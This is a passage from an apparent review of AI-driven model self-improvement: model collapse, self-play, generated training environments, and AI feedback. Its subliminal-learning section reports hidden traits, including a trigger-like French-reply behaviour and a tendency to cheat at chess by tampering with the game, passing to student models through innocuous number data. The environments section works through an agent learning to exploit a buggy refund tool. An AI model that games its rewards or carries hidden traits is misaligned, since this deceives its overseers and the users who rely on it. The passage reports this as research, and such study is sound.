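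| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The trained target beat the untrained one in 20 of the 24 settings. Some of those gains mean little, because each setting was run only once, often on just 100 tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a checkpoint that scored 64% when Claude Sonnet 5 selected it scored 52% in the final evaluation, so a rise from 61% to 65% could easily be noise. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is far too large to be noise. But the final evaluation reused the tasks that guided selection, so it doesn't show how the models would do on new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the reasoning and tool-use traces for every agent, so part of the gain is ordinary distillation from a strong teacher. The agents' own contribution was deciding what to ask for and what to keep.

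It is harder to tell whether the agents learned from feedback. Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 settings, or 58%. The median run had 4.5 valid attempts. If four or five attempts differed only by luck, at least one later attempt would beat the first 75 to 80% of the time, ignoring ties, so the 58% isn't evidence of learning. Single runs are more convincing. On AIME 2026, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

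Meng and colleagues also stress that, of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended with a lower score. The other five tied their best score. None could have ended higher, because a higher score would itself have been the best. Still, the money spent on those 23 runs after their peak brought no improvement.

In a separate trial, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself. The original model scored 33% on SWE-bench Pro. The agent's first scored attempt reached 8%, because its conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from the training records. Later attempts reached 21%. To check whether training itself did damage, the agent made an adapter that changed almost nothing, and the model scored 22% with it. Such a small change shouldn't lower the score by 11 points, so something besides bad data, perhaps the way the service ran the adapted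 model, may explain part of the shortfall.

### Model collapse

If each model is trained on the previous one's output, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it generate a replacement dataset. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process for several rounds. Later generations produced more and more of the text to which earlier ones assigned high probability, along with errors that the first would almost never have made. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the decline in performance.

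The abstract of *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* says that training on generated data causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails go first because a finite sample can miss rare cases. If a model learns word frequencies by counting the words in a 1,000-word text, a word with a true frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no descendant trained only on generated text can recover it.

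Overall variety shrinks much more slowly. Let $H$ be the probability that two randomly chosen words differ. When each generation learns from $N$ words written by the last, the expected value follows

$$H_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H_t$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, variety falls by 0.1% per generation, while each very rare word has a one-in-three chance of disappearing, so an average quality score could stay high while rare knowledge is lost. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because a neural network does more than count words and gives some probability to words it hasn't seen. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point, total collapse, as a model that puts all its probability on a single token.

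Critics mostly accept this result and object to the assumption that each generation throws away the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing data with accumulating it. In linear regression, where one can work out the error exactly, let $c = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, with $\sigma^2$ the noise, $d$ the number of coefficients to learn and $T$ the number of examples per round. After $n$ rounds the errors are

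$$\text{replace: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: at most } c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The error stays bounded when data accumulates because the batch added in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data, and its noise is weighted by the square of that share. If $c$ is 0.1, the error after ten rounds is 1.0 when each batch replaces the earlier data, but at most 0.155 when the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 0.164, however many rounds are run.

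Even a bounded error can be too large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic part of the data keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regularly adding new real data as another remedy. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) cites a proof that training only on synthetic data cannot avoid collapse.

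Another remedy is to check the samples, as STaR and DeepSeek-R1 do. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) argues that an outside verifier can produce gains in the near term because it adds information that the model lacks. In the long run, the model converges towards the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier passes on its bias. Verification doesn't restore the tails either. A filter that keeps correct solutions also drops most of the hard problems, as the arithmetic with eight attempts showed, so a model trained for many rounds on the filtered solutions could become more accurate but narrower.

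### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove only what it recognises, so it may miss traits that pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. In their original experiment, described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), they told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

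*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the separators between them. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and the researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

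Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why the student must share the teacher's base model. If both start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher on any outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. The same vector affects number sequences differently in different models, which would explain why a student with another base can't learn it.

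The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%.

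Tang and colleagues dispute both limits. They found transfer when all the weights were trained, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Sharing a base still mattered greatly in their number-sequence experiments. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base is therefore better understood as a condition for strong transfer than as a strict requirement. Most of these students were very small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged their language ability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*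 (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible with text that is more varied than number lists.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on traits more consequential than a liking for owls, always between a teacher and student that shared a base model. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to spelling. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also taught a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on that teacher's number sequences, the student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In the last experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model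 and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from a teacher that didn't tend to cheat.

These transfers were partial, and some needed soft labels. But when a model writes examples for its own next round of training, as in STaR and SEAL, the teacher and student automatically share a base model. Reading the examples wouldn't reveal a transfer, because the numbers look ordinary. Dubiński and colleagues could detect each transfer because they knew which trait to test for and had a control student to compare with.

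## Practice tasks, opponents and environments made by AI

When a learner plays an opponent or attempts a task, its actions affect what it encounters next, whereas a worked example stays the same whether or not the learner can already solve it. AI systems now supply the opponents, tasks and environments for this kind of practice, though the idea is older than language models.

### Self-play in games

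AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. One network chose the moves for both sides. In each position it gave every legal move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and estimated the final result as a number $v$. A search program used these numbers to explore likely continuations, and the share of its attention that each move received became a better set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. The rules then settled the result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training lowered

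$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The second part is the distillation loss, which uses the search as the teacher. It trains the network to immediately pick the moves it would otherwise find by looking ahead, so the next search starts from a better network.

A learner that plays against a copy of itself faces an equal opponent, which keeps the difficulty right. If the learner wins a fraction $p$ of its games, and we ignore draws, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.0099 when the learner wins 99% of its games, and such one-sided results give almost no information about which moves were good. The copy improves whenever the learner does, so nobody has to find stronger opponents.

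The rules make the score reliable because neither side can change what counts as a win. The network's estimate $v$ may be far too optimistic, but training repeatedly adjusts it towards actual results.

Winning against a copy shows only that a program is better than that copy, and both sides can share a weakness. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, needed deliberate exploration and a very large number of games to cover enough positions and keep training stable. It played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run. Even that much practice may leave gaps. In 2023, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the opponent.

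### Self-play with text

SPIN, a method from 2024, carries self-play over to language models. It needs a set of prompts with good reference answers. In each round, the previous version of the model writes its own answer $y'$ to every prompt, and the new version trains to tell the reference answer $y$ from it:

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = \lambda\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}\right]$$

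At the start of a round, the two versions are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, doubling the probability of the reference answer and halving the probability of the old answer gives $m = 1.39$ and a loss of 0.22. After several rounds, a 7-billion-weight model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 63.2%.

The analogy with AlphaZero is weaker for scoring, because SPIN treats the reference answer as the winner whether or not it is correct. A SPIN model also has nothing left to learn once it matches its references, whereas players learn the most from a game when they are evenly matched. Chen and colleagues note in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its training data. In SPIN's main experiment, ChatGPT had written the reference answers, so the method was making a small model's answers more like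 those of a larger one.

Wang, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) point out another problem in *SPACE*: losses of this type depend only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the probability of the reference answer falls to half its old value and that of the model's own answer falls to an eighth. Then $m$ is again 1.39 and the loss is again 0.22, even though the reference answer has become less likely. They trace unstable training in such methods to this neglect of absolute values.

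### Proposing tasks and solving them

In a method closer to AlphaZero, one model invents problems for another, or for itself. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it $k$ times, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. The solver trains on those marks, and the proposer trains on a reward that depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeeded.

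*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both propose and solve tasks, and restricted the tasks to short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The solver may have to predict the output or find an input that produces a given output. In the hardest kind of task, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the other half.

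Python runs every proposed program before the task can enter training. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The same run, not the model, supplies the correct answer. Practice starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each later prompt to the proposer includes a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

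The proposer's reward is $1-s$ if the solver sometimes succeeds, and 0 if it always or never does. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different rule:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

We can read $p$ as the success rate, though we correct this for R-Zero below. The reward is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $p = 0.9$.

Both rules give zero for tasks that the attempts always solve or always fail. All attempts at such a task score the same, so every group-relative advantage is zero. For tasks with a success rate $p$ between these extremes, the mean absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

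| Success rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | Average size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's rule gives the highest reward to tasks from which the solver has most to learn. Absolute Zero's rule favours tasks that the solver can barely solve, which pushes harder towards difficulty but also rewards tasks solved by luck. Its training signal doesn't vanish completely on very easy or very hard tasks, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with others on the same kind of task, not only on the same question. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) gives the highest reward to questions with a 75% success rate, on the grounds that they provide a steadier training signal, and gives no reward outside the range from 50% to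 90%.

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's coding average rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its mathematics average from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it was trained only on programs. Its combined score of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. That comparison slightly favours Absolute Zero, because the other model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero scored 46.8% without any selected problems, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on 57,000 of them.

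Little of this improvement seems to come from the proposer learning to write better tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and merely prompted the model for tasks, the plain 7B model still reached 45.4%, keeping about 80% of the gain over its starting score of 39.8%. Removing the earlier tasks that the proposer sees lowered the score more, to 43.8%. Variety seems to have mattered more than finely judged difficulty. Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the randomness of the model's outputs falls during Absolute Zero training, and falls more slowly when the proposer role gets no training.

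### Practice without a checker

Python can't check a mathematics problem written in words, so R-Zero uses a vote instead. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three stages.

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one is $p$, and the Challenger trains on the reward above, minus a penalty for repetition.
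2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains on the questions that are left, with the most common answer counted as correct.

So $p$ measures agreement, and equals the success rate only if the majority is right.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three general reasoning benchmarks. These figures come from the paper's tables and don't match its abstract, which gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points. With an untrained Challenger writing the questions, the mathematics average reached 45.0%, so training the Challenger accounted for most of the gain. For the 8-billion-weight model, it accounted for only about a third. Training the smaller model on problems labelled by people gave 50.6% on the same mathematics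 benchmarks, only 0.7 points more than R-Zero.

After the third round the score fell sharply. Smaller models peaked earlier, the smallest in the first round. Huang and colleagues first checked the answers using GPT-4o, which marked the majority answer right for 79% of the questions from the first round and 63% of those from the third. But the 0.6-billion-weight model began to decline when about 71% of its answers were right, and the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%, according to another model's grading. Wrong answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers suggest that a form of model collapse may contribute.

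### Questions with no answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol assess 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share of valid questions, meaning those with no missing conditions, ambiguous terms or contradictions, fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

This can happen because of how the Challenger is rewarded. Suppose it writes a question about how many ways six people can sit around a table, without saying whether rotations count as different. If half of the Solver's attempts give 720 and half give 120, agreement is 50%, so the question earns the highest possible reward and passes the filter. A properly worded version would earn nothing if the Solver always got it right.

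Li and colleagues found that the filter lowered the share of valid questions in the fifth round from 39.5% to 27.6%, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since answers to an ambiguous question should disagree, and it does remove those on which the answers vary widely. Li and colleagues' finding also casts some doubt on Huang and colleagues' evidence that the Challenger's questions get harder. A fixed Solver's accuracy on them dropped from 59% to 47%, but it would also have dropped if more of the questions had no right answer.

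Invalid questions make the Solver's training less effective. Li and colleagues built two training sets that shared 766 valid questions. One set also included 507 invalid questions, and the other included the same 507 after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The model scored 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9% after training on the set with repaired questions.

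A better reward alone may not fix this. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which a strict filter on the tasks entering training prevented collapse under every reward tested, while no reward prevented it without the filter. If a verifier is unreliable, bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next, so self-play tolerates less noise than training on a fixed set of tasks. R-Zero's filter selected for disagreement, but it needed to check whether the question made sense.

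The proposer's and solver's own scores are poor indicators of problems with the tasks. In the experiments in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), rewards rose over the rounds while a measure of the structure in the tasks fluctuated.

Some methods use outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the training pool. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents and uses a search engine to ground the questions and answers. Both give up some of the independence from human data that R-Zero aimed for, which I think is usually worthwhile.

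### The same question in new words

Once a proposer finds a type of question that earns a high reward, little in its training pushes it to produce other types. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in each batch by shared wording and lowers each question's reward by a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. Without the penalty, the average mathematics score in Huang and colleagues' tests fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.

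Questions with different wording can still pose the same problem, though. In a sample of 200 fifth-round questions, Li and colleagues found that three types made up 59.5%, and that the wording test had split the largest type into 22 groups. If one type fills 30% of a batch, each question of that type should lose 0.3 from its reward, but it loses only about 0.014 if the type is split evenly into 22 groups.

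*R-Diverse* (2026) adds that a penalty applied within each batch doesn't stop a proposer from returning to old types of problem in later rounds. *OCNR* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a detector to recognize past training problems from the solver's internal representation of them. The proposer loses reward for new problems that are too similar. Lee and colleagues report that this prevents the late decline and lets models improve over many more rounds.

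Li and colleagues ran OCNR themselves and got a smaller effect. Its best mathematics average on Qwen3-4B-Base was 49.6%, against 49.1% for R-Zero, and on a second model it was slightly behind. However, Li and colleagues have a rival method. They also compared only each method's best round out of five, which would hide most of OCNR's benefit because it is meant to remedy decline in later rounds.

Their own method, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions before self-play begins. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each new question with eight others, and the proposer gets no reward if any of the eight is of the same type. If a fraction $q$ of the batch is of that type, the question passes with probability about $(1-q)^8$, which is 43% at $q = 0.1$ and 6% at $q = 0.3$. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the untrained model and R-Zero was 11.6 points below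 it. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because R-Quest's solver learned to spot invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled.

### Environments written as code

An agent that books travel or repairs software acts many times and sees the result of each action, unlike a model that only answers a question. The agent therefore needs an environment that keeps track of the situation and determines what each action does. Real environments are slow, hard to reset and sometimes risky to practise in, so Ren and colleagues distinguish practice in grounded environments from practice in simulated stand-ins. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a stand-in must preserve the dynamics and consequences of the setting it represents.

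In one approach, a model writes the environment as an ordinary program. Agent World Model, from 2026, generated 1,000 such environments, covering everyday situations such as shopping. Each has a database and, on average, 35 tools that an agent can use to read or change it. Because the state is in a database, an item the agent deletes stays deleted, and a program can inspect the final state to help decide whether the agent did the job. Agents trained only in these environments did better on three benchmarks outside the collection. That is good evidence of transfer to other software tasks, though live systems are messier than benchmarks.

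A bug in a generated environment behaves the same way every time, so training can reinforce its use. For example, the refund tool in a generated shop might fail to check whether the customer ever paid. An agent might use this faulty refund in 1% of attempts, which always counts as success, and complete 40% of its other attempts honestly. If each round trains the agent to reproduce its successful attempts, the odds that it uses the faulty refund grow by a factor of $1/0.4 = 2.5$ per round. It would use the faulty refund in about half of all attempts after five rounds and 99% after ten. Its score in the practice shop would rise from about 41% to 99%, but it would then succeed less than 1% of the time in a real shop.

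### Environments that a model predicts

A model can predict what each action would lead to, instead of writing a program, and is then often called a world model. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a robot can use a world model to plan its next action or to generate experience for training. Only the second use supplies experience in the sense used here.

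Learners exploit errors in these simulators as well. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game, entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In a nearly deterministic version of the simulator, the agent survived for 2,086 time steps on average, because it had found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In the real game it lasted 193, no better than random play. Adding randomness to the simulator's predictions made such tricks unreliable, and the agent's average survival fell to 918 steps in the simulator but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

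DreamGym, from 2025, applies the idea to language agents. A language model reads the agent's action, reasons about its effect, and writes a description of the next state and a reward. It consults stored records of similar situations to keep its predictions close to the real environment. The system also generates variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical, the reported results were over 30% better than the alternatives. In environments where ordinary training does work, agents trained only in simulation matched agents trained in the real environment. Starting in simulation and finishing in the real environment improved results further, with far fewer real interactions.

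That last recipe seems the safest, because errors add up over a long task. If each prediction is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step episode has no errors with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, and a 50-step episode with probability 0.36. Real practice gives the agent a chance to unlearn whatever worked only in the simulator.

### Simulated users

The user makes up much of an AI assistant's environment. A developer can have a language model play the user, with a goal such as getting an essay written. The assistant then practises whole conversations and can learn, for instance, that asking a clarifying question early avoids several corrections later.

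A simulated user may be more patient and more articulate than a real one, and an assistant can adapt to those habits. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that long exchanges between models drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic, which would make the practice less varied, much as repeated questions do in R-Zero.

The best check is to try the trained assistant on people. CollabLLM, from 2025, trains an assistant by simulating how the conversation would continue after each reply and scoring the reply on the outcome. When 201 people used the resulting assistant to write documents, their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison models, and they spent 10.4% less time. In tests with simulated users and model judges, the same training had raised the interactivity rating by 46.3%. Because satisfaction and interactivity are different measures, we can't calculate how much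 of the gain was lost with real people, but some of it clearly carried over.

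## Preference judgments and rewards from AI

When no verifier can check an answer, a model can judge it instead, but training requires the judgment to be a number. Many methods start by having a model compare two answers, because a model that scores answers on a short scale often gives both the same score.

### From a comparison to a reward

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a model judge reads a request, two candidate answers and an instruction to name the better one as "1" or "2". A program then looks up the probabilities the model gives to those two tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.05, the label is 0.9 in favour of the first answer. This soft label records the judge's confidence as well as its choice.

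A reward model then learns from many such labels. It reads one answer at a time and returns a single number, $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two of these numbers into the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a)-r(b)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives $a$ a score of 1.5 and $b$ a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is about 0.69. If the judge's label is 0.9, the loss is $-(0.9\log 0.69 + 0.1\log 0.31) \approx 0.45$, and training widens the gap between the scores. The loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, which makes the predicted probability 0.9.

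The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. It also forces the preferences into a consistent order. If $a$ beats $b$ with probability 0.9 and $b$ beats $c$ with probability 0.9, then $a$ must beat $c$ with probability about 0.99. No set of rewards can represent a judge that prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, so the reward model has to average over such contradictions.

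Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains its reward model in the same way, but on labels from people. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes switching to AI labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers $a$ with the probability that an AI does. It then matters how closely the two probabilities agree and how any difference affects the trained model.

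### Constitutional AI

Lee and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution.

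In the first stage, the model revises its own harmful answers. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then prompts it to identify what is harmful about that answer and rewrite it. The model repeats this four times, each time with a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers serve as learning experience, and the resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning.

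AI feedback becomes the reward in the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them, such as a request to pick what a wise and friendly person would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become a soft label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons and all of the principles.

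When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it usually settled on one option in its written reasoning, so its labels were close to 0 or 1 and the trained assistant gave extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped. It may have helped because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 pushes the two rewards 4.6 apart, while a label of 0.6 pushes them only 0.41 apart. The limit preserves the feedback model's preferred answer but removes most of its unjustified confidence.

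Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI labels, because the older human labels had often rewarded evasive replies, whereas Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the new evaluation to prefer replies that engaged with the request. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions. Still, an advantage of the method is that developers can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel everything without hiring people.

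Too much training against the reward model made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to most replies to harmful prompts. For example, it told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model presumably scored such phrases highly whether or not they suited the conversation.

### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which Constitutional AI had not done. Using Google's PaLM 2 models, they trained one policy on AI preferences and another on human preferences, then asked people to rate the results.

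Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. In a separate test, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

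The labelling model was much larger than the policy it trained, so some of the gain may be distillation. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller the same size as the policy, evaluators still preferred the trained summariser 68% of the time. The process still relied on people, because Lee and colleagues chose the labelling prompts by how well the results agreed with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task.

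They also tried training without a reward model. A reward model learns from answers written by the initial policy, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Instead, the judge scored every new answer directly from 1 to 10. The possible scores are averaged, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and the average is then rescaled to a reward between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the average is 7.7 and the reward is about 0.49. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint from which training started, and evaluators preferred the trained model to that checkpoint 66% of the time.

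These 2023 results come from tasks such as summarising Reddit posts, where most people can judge the output well. They show that AI labels could replace human labels on such tasks, but provide little evidence about answers that only an expert could assess.

### Models that reward themselves

The judge in Lee and colleagues' experiments stayed the same while the policy improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the judge changed too, because the same model wrote answers, scored them and then trained on the scores. The updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

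They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores each answer out of five, three times, and a program averages the scores.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO.

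DPO needs no reward model. Its loss has the same form as SPIN's, given earlier, but a judge picks the winning and losing answers. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the previous round's model.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. They count three iterations, but the first was ordinary fine-tuning, so only two rounds used self-rewarding. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over those two rounds.

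The model also became a better judge, though most of that improvement came before self-rewarding began. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when trained without the judging examples and 78.7% when trained with them. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised agreement to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's judging improved because judging is itself an instruction-following task.

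*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. Each round trains the model to double its preference for one answer over another, measured as the difference in their log-probabilities. This squares the ratio between their probabilities. If the model initially gives the right answer 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25 after one round and about 5.1 after two, so the right answer's probability rises to 0.69 and then 0.84. If the right answer starts at 0.4, its probability falls to 0.31 and then 0.16. A prompted judge doesn't work exactly like this, but the example fits Yuan and colleagues' view that their training mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has.

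### Why the gains level off

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the method for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by about five points in each of the first two rounds, then by 1.4 points in the third and 2.6 in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the score rose from 6.3 to 9.4 by the third round, then fell to 8.8 in the fourth, a drop well within the margin of error.

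They found that the winning and losing answers were becoming alike as the model stopped producing bad ones. GPT-4o-mini scored both, and the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. When two answers are almost the same, changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely, so the two halves of the DPO update nearly cancel.

Wang and colleagues therefore took losing answers from the first model and better winning answers from a temporary, further-trained copy of the model. Two rounds with both changes took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary rounds. Four rounds with only the first change reached 29.1%, so almost all of the gain came from keeping bad answers available.

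*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried a different remedy. Its premise is that Yuan and colleagues trained the model to answer and left its judging to improve as a side effect. Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgments of an answer and picks the more accurate one. A program turned these choices into pairs of good and bad judgments, and the model trained on them alongside pairs of good and bad answers.

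The table below gives AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, for the two approaches. Only the last two columns can be compared with each other, because the models and graders otherwise differ.

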